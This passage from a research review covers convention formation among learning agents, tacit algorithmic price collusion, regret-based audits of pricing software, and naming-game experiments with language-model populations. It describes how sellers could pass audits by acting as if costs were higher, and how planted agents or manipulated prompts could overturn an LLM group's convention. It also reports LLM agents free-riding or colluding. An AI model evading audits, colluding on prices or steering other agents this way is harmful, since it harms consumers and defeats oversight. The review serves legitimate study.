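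The convention that emerges need not be the one with the highest payoff. Suppose that *A* still pays 10 if both agents choose it and nothing otherwise, but that *B* pays 8 if both choose it and 6 to an agent whose partner chooses *A*. An agent now prefers *A* only if it expects more than two thirds of the others to play *A*. The group will mostly play *B*, although everyone would earn more at *A*. Economists call *B* risk-dominant because it is the better choice for an agent who thinks its partner is equally likely to choose either.

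In *Building Stable Conventions*, Newton (2018) reviews and extends earlier work showing that the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on any network of interactions, provided that agents choose best replies and are equally likely to make any mistake. Newton shows that agents may follow quite different rules, such as imitating whoever earns most, and still favour the same convention, as long as each rule is suitably biased towards it.

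The assumption about mistakes affects which conventions last. If agents experiment more under one convention than under another, they may abandon that convention more often, even though it takes more mistakes to escape. According to the literature reviewed in *The Explanation of Social Conventions by Melioration Learning* (Zschache, 2017), different conventions can coexist in different parts of a network if agents make no mistakes.

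In all these models, the outcome depends on the agents' own payoffs, their mistakes and whom they interact with. Harm to outsiders has no effect, so if one of two conventions is bad for customers, the process favours the other only if it is safer for the agents.

### Learning from many partners

Young's agents know the payoffs and something about what others have done. Computer scientists have asked whether simpler learners can form conventions with less information. In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau let agents learn from repeated play against changing members of a population, and called this "social learning" to distinguish it from learning against one fixed opponent. The difference matters for collusion because two sellers in the same market can reward or punish each other for past behavior, which agents cannot do if they don't recognize their partners.

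Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, placed 225 agents on a 15 by 15 grid. Agents earned 4 each if they drove on the same side of the road and lost 1 each otherwise. In every round each agent met another from its neighbourhood, and the researchers counted a norm as established once the average payoff reached 3.5. (They call it a norm, although these agents have no idea of obligation.) The time this took depended strongly on how the agents learned:

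| Learning method | How it works | Rounds until agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff | about 100 |
| WoLF-PHC | shifts probability towards better actions, faster when losing | about 1,000 |
| Fictitious play | replies to the observed frequency of others' actions | about 50,000 |

These rounds are longer than those of Shoham and Tennenholtz because all the agents play in each one. Even the Q-learners had about 100 meetings each, compared with an average of 16 in the earlier trials. Populations that mixed two methods usually took longer than the faster method alone but less time than the slower one, and Q-learners sped up the others.

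Agents that met only their four nearest neighbours agreed faster than agents that could meet anyone. This surprised the researchers, who had thought small neighbourhoods might develop rival conventions that would take a long time to resolve. They suggest that neighbours meet each other more often and so learn to coordinate quickly enough to outweigh this delay.

Zschache gave agents even less information. They could see neither the game's payoffs nor their partners' choices, and they picked the action that had earned them the most on average, except for a random choice 10% of the time. This is a form of Q-learning that ignores future rewards. Networks of 50 such agents still formed conventions, and in the long run they settled on the risk-dominant one if there was one. But when Zschache simulated 50,000 separate pairs, some settled on an option that was riskier and worse for both agents.

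Most of this evidence comes from simulations, so it may not extend to other settings. *Modeling the Emergence and Convergence of Norms* (Brooks, Iba and Sen, 2011) partly addresses this limitation with a mathematical model whose predictions match the results of large simulations. The model can also guarantee some aspects of the agents' behaviour, which simulations alone cannot.

### Why agents may never reach an equilibrium

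All the games so far have two actions and equilibria that are easy to find. In general, computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even for two players. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but the only known general methods may need an extremely long chain of steps to reach it, and no polynomial-time method is known for any PPAD-complete problem. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomize, so the difficulty is finding one, whereas a useful social law may not exist at all.

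This limits what agents can achieve by learning. If some simple learning process quickly reached an equilibrium in every game, a computer could find equilibria quickly by simulating it. Like the hardness result for designing laws, this one concerns the worst case, so agents may still learn quickly in particular games.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, found a different obstacle, which would remain even if agents had unlimited computing power. They call a learning process uncoupled if each player's adjustments can depend on the other players' actions but not on their payoffs. This is a natural assumption for competing firms, which seldom know each other's costs. They prove that no smooth, deterministic process of this kind, in which players respond only to the current situation, is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game, even if each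 game has just one equilibrium.

One of their examples has three players with two options each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses either option half the time. The argument that they cannot be sure to reach it goes as follows:

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly. Player 1's equilibrium probability then moves from 50% to, say, 52%, while the other two stay at 50%.
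2. If the process leads to equilibrium in this new game, player 1 must stop adjusting at 52%.
3. Player 1 does not know player 3's payoffs and cannot tell the two games apart. It must therefore also stop at 52% in the original game, as long as the others are at 50%.
4. The same holds for any small deviation and for each of the three players, so none of them corrects its own deviations. Hart and Mas-Colell show that some small disturbance must then push the players away from the equilibrium.

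The argument does not depend on how clever or selfish the players are. What prevents convergence is their lack of information about one another.

Uncoupled processes can still reach equilibrium in some families of games, including two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and games that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out inferior actions. The sellers' game from the first section belongs to the second family because the low price is better whatever the rival does, so the theorem can't explain high prices there. Because of the theorem, though, nobody can assume that independent pricing agents in more complicated markets will reach the competitive benchmark just by adapting.

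Randomness and memory also help. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who search by random trial and error and remember the last two periods can follow uncoupled procedures that reach an equilibrium with probability 1, if the game has one in which nobody randomizes.

Uncoupled processes can also always reach a correlated equilibrium, in which players base their actions on a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and none gains by ignoring it. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude, partly in jest, that coordination must enter through either the learning process or the kind of equilibrium it leads to.

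### Steering a population with planted agents

A designer who doesn't control most agents may still influence which convention they form by including a few that never change their action. In the example with 16 agents, *A* yields 10 and *B* yields 6, and the group normally needs ten mistakes to leave *A* and six to leave *B*. If four of the 16 always choose *B*, leaving *A* takes only six mistakes by the others, so the two conventions are equally stable. With five such agents, the group spends most of its time at *B* in the long run, although *B* yields less. With eleven, the others switch to *B* immediately.

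When both options pay the same, a single planted agent is enough to move the population toward its option in this model, but the effect could take billions of rounds to appear, so the speed of learning is more informative in practice. Mukherjee and colleagues replaced up to four of their 225 learners with agents that always drove on the right. One such agent made no difference, two made the population agree faster, a third added little, and a fourth sped up agreement further. Four agents are less than 2% of the population, but the researchers could not predict how the effect would grow as more were added.

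They also planted two agents that disagreed, one always driving on the right and the other always on the left. The learners still settled on a single side in every run, and each side won about equally often. Even learners next to a planted agent sometimes adopted the opposite side, perhaps because most of their other neighbours were learners too. Other researchers have since planted such committed minorities among language-model agents.

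This method works in coordination games because learners benefit from following the planted agents. It can also support a harmful convention, depending on who plants the agents. In the sellers' market, a planted seller that always charges 2 protects customers directly, as banning one seller from charging the high price would. A planted seller that always charges 5 has little influence in a single round because its rival earns more by undercutting it. Its influence may grow if the same sellers meet repeatedly and react to each other's past prices.

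## Why repeated pricing can settle on high prices, in theory

When two sellers of the same product set prices only once, each gains by undercutting the other, so a high price cannot hold. When they set prices repeatedly, each must weigh the immediate gain from undercutting against how its rival will price afterwards, and this can keep prices high without any agreement. Theorists have also found that high prices can occur without sellers punishing each other for undercutting, and they disagree about whether to call this collusion.

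### How punishment supports a high price

In the market from the first section, each of two sellers charges 5 or 2. Suppose both charge 5 until one of them charges 2, and then both charge 2 forever, a strategy called a grim trigger. A seller that undercuts earns 32 instead of 25 in that round, a gain of 7, but earns 16 instead of 25 in every later round, a loss of 9 each time.

The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A loss of 9 in every later round is equivalent to a loss of 9δ / (1 − δ) today, which is at least 7 if δ is at least 7/16, or about 0.44. Sellers that value future profit this much keep the price at 5. The threat is also credible, because once both charge 2, neither gains by charging anything else.

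This is an instance of the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give a simple version in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*. If a combination of actions gives every player a higher payoff than some Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, and all players are patient enough, then the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium in which they choose that combination in every round.

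Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive how patient sellers must be to sustain a high price when they can choose any price. Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product at the same cost and together earn a profit of Π per round at the high price.

1. If all keep to the high price, each earns Π/*n* per round. This stream of profits is worth Π / (*n*(1 − δ)) today.
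2. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns almost Π once. The others then lower their prices to cost forever, so it earns nothing more.
3. Keeping to the high price is at least as good if Π / (*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The discount factor must therefore be at least 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. Each additional seller makes the high price harder to sustain, because everyone's share shrinks while a seller that undercuts still captures the whole market. If shares are unequal, the smallest seller is the most tempted to undercut. A seller with a 20% share needs a discount factor of at least 0.8.

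The size of the profit cancels out in step 3. As Nilssen notes in *Strategic Competition*, the same argument therefore works for any price above cost up to the monopoly price, so there are infinitely many equilibria. Pricing at cost in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. Ivaldi and colleagues add that theory does not predict which of these equilibria an industry will reach.

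### Faster repricing and visible prices

In a 2022 lecture at MIT, the economist Glenn Ellison explains that the relevant discount factor covers the time between a seller's price cut and its rivals' response. A faster response leaves less time to profit from undercutting. The table applies the condition above, assuming an interest rate of 10% a year.

| Time until rivals respond | Discount factor | Most sellers that can sustain the high price |
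|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.24 | not even two |
| 1 year | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1 month | 0.992 | 126 |
| 1 day | 0.9997 | about 3,800 |

The top row could describe makers of fighter jets, whose government orders may come 15 years apart. The bottom row covers sellers whose software checks rivals' prices every day. Ellison does not believe the larger numbers. He doubts that 100 firms typically collude when they take a month to notice a price cut, and concludes that collusion must be harder than this simple model suggests.

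One likely reason is that sellers often cannot see whether a rival has cheated. Ellison illustrates this with a model that goes back to the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter. Two sellers compete for a business customer who orders nothing in some months. A seller that makes no sales in a month cannot tell whether the customer ordered nothing or the rival secretly offered a discount. If the sellers ignored months without sales, secret discounts would go unpunished, so they have to start a price war even though nobody may have cheated.

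These price wars can be short. If the customer orders nothing in 10% of months and the monthly discount factor is 0.99, two months of pricing at cost are enough to deter cheating. The sellers then charge the monopoly price in ten months out of twelve, on average. If they could see each other's prices, they could charge it every month.

A high price is also harder to sustain when sellers differ. In the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), this happens if one seller is less patient than the other or sees less of its rival's prices. Seeing less matters because a seller that cannot reliably detect a price cut cannot credibly threaten to punish it.

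A marketplace's designer can influence how quickly sellers change their prices and how visible those prices are. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers change their prices at different times, collusive outcomes depend strongly on which information their algorithms use, and cites this as support for restricting that information. But hiding prices also makes it harder for customers to find the cheapest seller.

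### When a successful convention is a cartel

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's 1997 model, the rational convention in the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate, which for sellers means charging the cartel price. The model has a central authority enforce the convention, but patient sellers that meet repeatedly don't need one, because the threat of a price war is enough to keep them from undercutting each other.

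Researchers often judge the emergence of a convention by how many agents agree, how quickly they agree, or how much they earn. A stable cartel would score well on all of these measures, so they do not show whether a convention benefits outsiders. A study has to measure outsiders' payoffs separately.

### What regret means

The folk theorem concerns sellers that take their rivals' future reactions into account. Many learning algorithms don't, and computer scientists measure their performance by regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by following some simple alternative strategy, given what its rivals actually charged.

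*Best-in-hindsight regret* compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by always charging the best single price. *Swap regret* compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by replacing each price with the best alternative every time it charged that price.

Suppose two sellers compete for one customer per round in whole-number prices, have no costs, and split the sale if their prices are equal. Over ten rounds, one of them has this record:

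| Rounds | Rival's price | Seller's price | Seller's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 45 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The seller earned 55. The best single price, 9, would have earned 45, so the seller has no best-in-hindsight regret. But if it had charged 3 every time it charged 4, it would have earned 15 in those rounds instead of 10, so its swap regret is 5, or 0.5 per round. Of the two measures, only swap regret shows that the seller sometimes matched its rival's price when undercutting would have earned more.

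A no-regret algorithm guarantees that average best-in-hindsight regret shrinks towards zero, whatever the rivals do. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a standard one that gradually raises the probability of options that would have done well so far. With ten possible prices, its average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 3% of the largest possible profit per round. Such algorithms can be converted into ones without swap regret. If all players use these, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium.

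### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that a no-regret algorithm can end up charging high prices if its rival follows a simple fixed strategy. In the paper's basic model, one customer per round buys from the cheaper of two sellers, and neither seller has costs. If prices run from 1 to 100 cents, the competitive price is at most 2 cents and the monopoly price is 100 cents.

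Suppose seller A uses a no-regret algorithm while seller B picks a price at random in every round and never reacts to A. If A charges 50 cents, it gets the customer about half the time and averages about 25 cents per round. A higher price would lose too many sales and a lower one would earn too little per sale, so A learns to charge about 50 cents. B then sells only when its price is below 50 cents, and earns about 12.5 cents per round. Customers pay 37.5 cents on average, many times the competitive price.

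B can do better by choosing its probabilities more carefully. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best fixed mix of prices for B and found that A earns almost the same against this mix at any price from 36 to 98 cents. If B adjusts the mix slightly, 98 cents becomes A's best choice. Each seller then earns about 36 cents per round, and customers pay about 73 cents on average.

The researchers also prove, more generally, that whenever one seller (A) uses a no-regret algorithm and the other (B) earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, the average price stays at or above a fixed share of the monopoly price, however finely prices are divided. They can prove a share of only about 1%, so the larger figures come from computation. Both sellers benefit, because B must often charge a high price to earn a good profit, and A could profit from some fixed price below it. Since A's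 algorithm has no regret, A earns at least about as much as it would have at that fixed price.

B never reacts to anything, so it cannot threaten A. If A's algorithm also has no swap regret and B uses its best fixed mix, neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm, including one that makes threats.

If both sellers use suitable learning algorithms, prices instead fall close to the competitive level. Neither seller has a good reason to charge 100 cents, so both learn to avoid it. The highest remaining price is then 99 cents, which they learn to avoid for the same reason, and so on.

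In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) extend this argument to a broad class of algorithms that stop using a price if some other price would have earned more in nearly every past round. The class includes all algorithms without swap regret. Nisan and Zerah prove that two identical sellers using such algorithms almost always end up within two price steps of the competitive price, even if some customers prefer the more expensive product.

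Nisan and Zerah construct algorithms that have no best-in-hindsight regret but still reach arbitrarily high prices together when customers have to buy from one of the sellers. According to *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Nadav and Piliouras showed for one type of market that if all sellers use no-regret algorithms, the price approaches the competitive level as the number of sellers grows.

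An algorithm can also remember past prices and still belong to Nisan and Zerah's class. Q-learning falls outside the class because it takes future profits into account, so a Q-learning agent may keep charging a price that earns less in every round if cutting it would lower profits later. A designer could therefore require all sellers to use algorithms from this class, which would lead to competitive prices without prescribing any price. But if only A complies, B can earn far more by using a fixed mix of high prices.

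### High prices from poor exploration

Sellers may also charge too much because they never learn that a lower price would earn more. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe work by Hansen and co-authors on identical algorithms that make no random choices. In the two-price market, two such sellers would always change their prices together. Each would earn 25 when both charge 5 and 16 when both charge 2, and would conclude that 5 is the better price. Neither would learn that it could earn 32 by charging 2 while the other charges 5.

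Other learners have similar trouble if they observe only the profit from the price they charged. According to Hartline's review, Asker and co-authors found that Q-learning agents without memory reached competitive prices when they also learned what other prices would have earned, but charged higher prices without this information. These agents could not have punished a rival, since they did not remember what it had done.

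A firm might instead estimate how its sales respond to its own price and then choose the most profitable price, ignoring its rivals. If both firms tend to raise prices at the same time, each loses fewer customers than it would by raising its price alone. Both then underestimate how much customers care about price and charge too much.

Researchers disagree about whether firms' prices have to move together for repeated pricing to settle on high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reviews two recent studies in which firms reached the competitive price when they experimented independently, and high prices arose only with coordinated experiments or imitation. It argues that simple pricing systems can produce high prices more generally, without threats or punishment.

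### Is it collusion if nobody punishes?

Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if punishment sustains them, and attribute other high prices to a failure to optimize. That explanation fits sellers that explore too little, but not sellers A and B in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' counterexample, because neither can gain by changing its algorithm.

Hartline agrees that B is not competing, but points out that an observer can't tell a clever seller that leads its rival to higher prices from an ignorant one that charges too much. He therefore defines competitive behaviour instead of collusion. A seller behaves competitively if its swap regret shrinks to zero, which any seller can achieve whatever the others do. If B prices at random, it fails this test, because it earns 12.5 cents per round when it could have earned 49 by always undercutting A's price of 50.

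Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning led to them. By that standard, a comparison of designed rules and emergent conduct should start with prices. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, since better exploration would not stop patient sellers from punishing each other.

In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer wrote that tacit price coordination is undesirable, but that it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for it. He asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions.

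### Auditing sellers by their regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that measures a seller's swap regret, which takes the rivals' actual prices as given and ignores how they would have reacted later. In the two-price market, if both sellers always charge 5, each earns 25 per round but would have earned 32 by undercutting. Each therefore has a regret of 7 per round and fails the test, even if it kept its price high because it feared a price war.

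The audit works as follows:

1. The seller records each price it charges, the resulting sales and the probability with which its software chose each possible price.
2. The auditor uses the random variation in prices to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices.
3. The auditor calculates the seller's swap regret for every plausible level of its costs. The seller passes if its regret is low for at least one of them.

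The auditor does not need the source code, which may reveal little about how a complex algorithm behaves, but the test may need a great deal of data. Suppose the software chooses each of ten prices at least 5% of the time, and the auditor tolerates a regret of 5% of the highest price and a 5% chance of error. Hartline's formula then gives about 85 million rounds, ignoring constants, and halving the tolerated regret quadruples that number. A round can be a single customer's visit, and fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but small sellers could struggle to supply so much data.

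The original test also required software to try every price occasionally, even prices a seller had good reasons to avoid. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement. For prices the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data. The paper also shows that the audit should not use best-in-hindsight regret, because a rival can manipulate many common no-regret algorithms into charging high prices, and both sellers would pass that weaker test.

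Sellers can still pass the stronger test by behaving as if their costs were higher than they are. In an example from the 2024 paper, one seller has a cost of 0.10 and would charge about 0.50 in competition, but charges 0.60 when it colludes. If its cost were about 0.26, 0.60 would be the best response to its rival's price. An auditor who finds that cost plausible would pass the seller. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with simulated Q-learning agents and concluded that regulators may have to investigate which costs are reasonable in each market. A seller could also pass while ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

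Some legislators have instead proposed banning both explicit and implicit communication between pricing algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that this could backfire. They prove that in some games, algorithms without swap regret inevitably pick up useful information from each other's behaviour, which lets them earn more than any fixed choice would. A complete ban on such information could therefore rule out algorithms that find competitive prices. The proof uses specially constructed games, so it does not show how often this happens in real markets.

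An audit also has to cover every seller in the market to guarantee competitive prices. If it covered only seller A, A would pass while B's fixed mix of high prices kept both sellers' prices far above the competitive level.

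## Experiments on conventions among language models

Mathematical models of convention formation give each agent a fixed rule for responding to its past interactions. Agents built on large language models have no such written rule, so researchers have to run experiments to learn whether these agents form conventions and which ones they favour.

### The naming game

Most of this research uses the naming game, which resembles the corridor game with names in place of sides. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents that all used the same model. *Science Advances* published the study in May 2025. Each interaction works as follows:

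1. Two randomly chosen agents each receive a list of the same ten letters, in random order.
2. Each picks a letter without knowing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's next prompt lists its last five games, with both players' choices and the points it earned.

The prompt tells the agent to maximise its own points, given how the other player behaves. It describes the same partner for 100 rounds and doesn't mention a wider group, although the agent meets a random partner each time. If the whole group adopts one letter, this is a by-product of many attempts to match a single partner.

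Two agents that pick at random from ten letters match 10% of the time. Groups using Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each settled on a single letter by population round 15. A population round is long enough for each agent to play once or twice on average. Groups using the older Llama 2 also agreed but took longer. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents needed about as many population rounds as groups of 24, which fits the theoretical result that the number of meetings per agent grows slowly with group size.

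### How unbiased agents form a biased group

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even though every letter earned the same reward. When Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, groups converged on A, which is easy to explain because single agents also chose A far more often than any other letter. But groups also favoured certain letters when single agents had no measurable preference.

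To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M.

After one game, an agent that matched its partner repeats its letter about 99% of the time, and an agent that failed to match switches to its partner's letter about 97% of the time. Averaged over the four possible histories, the probability of choosing M is 48.7%, still too close to half to count as a bias.

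The bias appears after two games. The table gives the probability that the agent picks M in its third game.

| First two games | Agent began with Q | Agent began with M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed twice | 0.549 | 0.848 | 0.699 |
| Matched, then failed | 0.936 | 0.159 | 0.548 |
| Failed, then matched | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.502 |
| Matched twice | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.505 |

An agent that treated the two letters alike would average 0.5 in every row. The overall average is 0.563, and nearly four fifths of the excess comes from agents that failed twice. Most of these agents have tried both letters without success, so their history gives them little guidance, and they pick M 70% of the time. M's small lead then grows, because agents match on M more often as more of them choose it, and an agent that has matched almost always keeps its letter.

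The size of the effect depends on the model. With the same two letters, M won in all 40 groups using Llama 3, 36 of 40 using Llama 2, and 26 of 40 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A fair coin flipped 40 times would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about one time in twelve, so this pair of letters provides only weak evidence of a group bias in Claude.

### What a designer could learn from one agent

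A designer who asked a single Llama 3.1 agent for its first choice would have expected M and Q to win about equally often. Testing its second choice too would have suggested a slight advantage for Q, but Q never won. The table comes entirely from tests of single agents, however, so a designer can find the bias with one agent by testing how it responds to different histories.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded the probability of each choice for every possible memory, then simulated groups from these records without running the model again. The simulations agreed closely with experiments in which the models chose directly. Two names and a memory of five games allow only 1,365 possible memories, but ten names would allow about 10 billion, and agents that converse freely have far too many possible histories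 to list. A designer of a realistic system would therefore probably have to test groups directly.

The study, which first appeared as a preprint in October 2025, used this method on eleven pairs of socially sensitive words and four models. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents had, or create one where they had none. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Given "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across the four models, but Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

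Tests on small groups may also mislead designers. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won in 60% of simulations with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. For every model and word pair, groups above a certain size always picked the same word if they reached agreement. This threshold ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, so a test with ten agents could show varied outcomes that would disappear in a larger deployment.

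Flint and colleagues call these gaps "collective misalignment", meaning that the group's choice differs from the preferences of single agents. The term doesn't imply a conflict with human values.

### How large a group can agree

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) asked how many agents can reach agreement. Their agents receive no rewards and have no memory of earlier steps. In each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of every other agent's current opinion, A or B, and chooses its own. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a slightly different title.

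Nearly all the models followed the majority in a way that one formula describes well:

probability of choosing A = ½ × [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

Here *m* is the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B, tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% of the group holds A, *m* is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1 then chooses A about 60% of the time, so the majority does not grow. With a β of 3, it chooses A about 77% of the time, and the majority grows.

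For everyone to agree within a reasonable time, β must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But in most models β falls as the group grows, so agreement becomes very unlikely beyond a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group they tested. They compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group.

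The limit on group size depends on the setup as well as the model. In the naming game, Llama 3 agents agreed in groups of 200, where each agent was rewarded for matching its partner and saw only its own recent games instead of a long list of opinions. A designer can therefore make agreement easier or harder by choosing what agents see. A market with a handful of sellers is far below even the lowest of these three limits, so capping the number of agents would do little to prevent agreement there.

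Agreement can also be a problem. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* describes a follow-up study by the same team in which groups of agents unanimously made wrong decisions.

### Overturning an established convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many committed agents it takes to change a convention. They gave every agent a memory in which all recent games had succeeded with one letter. They then made some agents choose the other letter every time and recorded the smallest number that made the whole group switch.

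| Model | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Both letters earn the same reward, so the difference between the columns must come from how the models respond to their histories. For every model except Claude, the letter that groups tended to choose on their own was also harder to replace.

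Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. A convention that designers set in advance may therefore not last, even in a group that starts with a shared history of success, if the group favours another pattern more. An explicit instruction to use Q might have kept the groups on it, but the experiment didn't include one. Ashery and colleagues also note that attackers could exploit low thresholds by planting agents or manipulating their prompts.

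### Newer models and mixed groups

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the game with twelve models that anyone can download. Ten formed conventions in at least 90% of runs, and two never did. Bin Tareaf also tested nine of the ten against committed minorities. Seven gave up their convention when the minority reached between 20% and 40% of the group, while two kept it at 40%, the largest share tested.

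Small changes in wording could affect whether a convention formed. When Bin Tareaf presented the agents' character description as a table instead of a sentence, the share of Phi-3 groups that formed a convention fell from 90% to zero. Agents using a small version of Llama 3.1 had never formed a convention, but they always did once they were told to be self-interested.

Bin Tareaf at first showed every agent the names in the same order. Agents agreed quickly, mostly because they tended to pick the same names, not because they adjusted to each other. When each agent saw the names in a separate random order, seven of the eight models tested still reached agreement every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so a shared order can't explain their results. Bin Tareaf's result does suggest that copies of one model can sometimes coordinate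 with very little interaction.

Some critics suspect that models only appear to form conventions because their training data includes descriptions of such experiments. Ashery and colleagues reply that an agent could not learn from any published experiment which of two equivalent names will win. They also found a group bias when they used random strings as names.

In the most recent study, *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed models of different strength from seven families, including GPT-5 and Claude 5. In the Claude experiment, eight agents ran on each of Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Every agent began with a memory full of its own model's label, a meaningless five-letter string. The prompt included no reward or instruction to agree.

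In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest's. With only two models, the stronger one won 67% of trials in the GPT-5 family and 81% in the Claude 5 family. When Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models of similar size from different families, none clearly dominated.

The researchers attribute this to how agents use their memory. Suppose an agent's memory holds 12 copies of one label and 8 of another. An agent that chose labels in proportion to its memory would say the more common one 60% of the time. Stronger models say it more often than that, so they keep repeating their original label while weaker models drift towards that label. The researchers fitted this explanation only to open-weight models.

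Newer models and mixed groups also form conventions, but the outcome depends on which models take part. A strong model can have an effect similar to that of a committed minority, even without being told to hold its position. The experiment didn't include committed agents, so it doesn't show how many would be needed to overturn a convention among the newest models.

Models also have unequal influence in other tasks. In *KoAGE* (2026), mixed groups of four models coined names, and two of the models, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3 Flash, proposed 25 of the 31 names that groups adopted. People may resist influence from AI models. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants were less willing to adopt an expression from a partner they believed was an AI, though they were less reluctant in groups with many AI agents.

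### Norms that restrain self-interest

In a naming game, nobody outside the group loses anything if the agents settle on M instead of Q, and no agent gains by breaking the convention. The experiments therefore can't show whether agents would avoid a convention that harms outsiders, or whether they would keep to a convention when they could gain by breaking it. Other games test the second question.

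Bin Tareaf ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds with the same twelve models. Ten of them cooperated in more than 70% of rounds, while people typically do so in 20% to 50%. For two sellers, cooperating would mean keeping the price high. But the models' cooperation depended on how the game was described. Describing the agents as self-interested eliminated cooperation in two models, and listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered it by 58 percentage points in another.

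Bin Tareaf also tested punishment in a public goods game. Four agents each receive 20 points per round and choose how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every agent, so the contributor loses 0.6 points while the group receives 1.6 in total. An agent that contributes nothing ends the round with 12 more points than if it had contributed everything. In one version, agents could then spend 1 point to take 3 away from another agent. Spending 4 points would cancel the free rider's gain, and if the free rider responded by contributing everything, the punisher would gain 8 points in every later round.

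In experiments with people, the option to punish raises contributions. Among the language models, it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, and contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent most on punishment. One possible reason is that punishment had little to correct, since without it contributions declined over the game in only one of eleven models, whereas they usually decline among people. Designers can't assume that agents will use punishment as people do.

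Models that reason before they answer may cooperate less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without them, and found that reasoning models become free-riders. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, an instruction to think step by step reduced one model's cooperation by 99 percentage points. However, the only model in that test that was trained to reason still cooperated in 73% of rounds.

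Shared resources pose a similar problem, since each agent gains by taking more but the resource collapses if everyone does. In the 2024 GovSim experiment, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies the same failure with a shared energy supply. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, concludes that more capable agents can do worse as a group when they compete for scarce resources such as charging slots.

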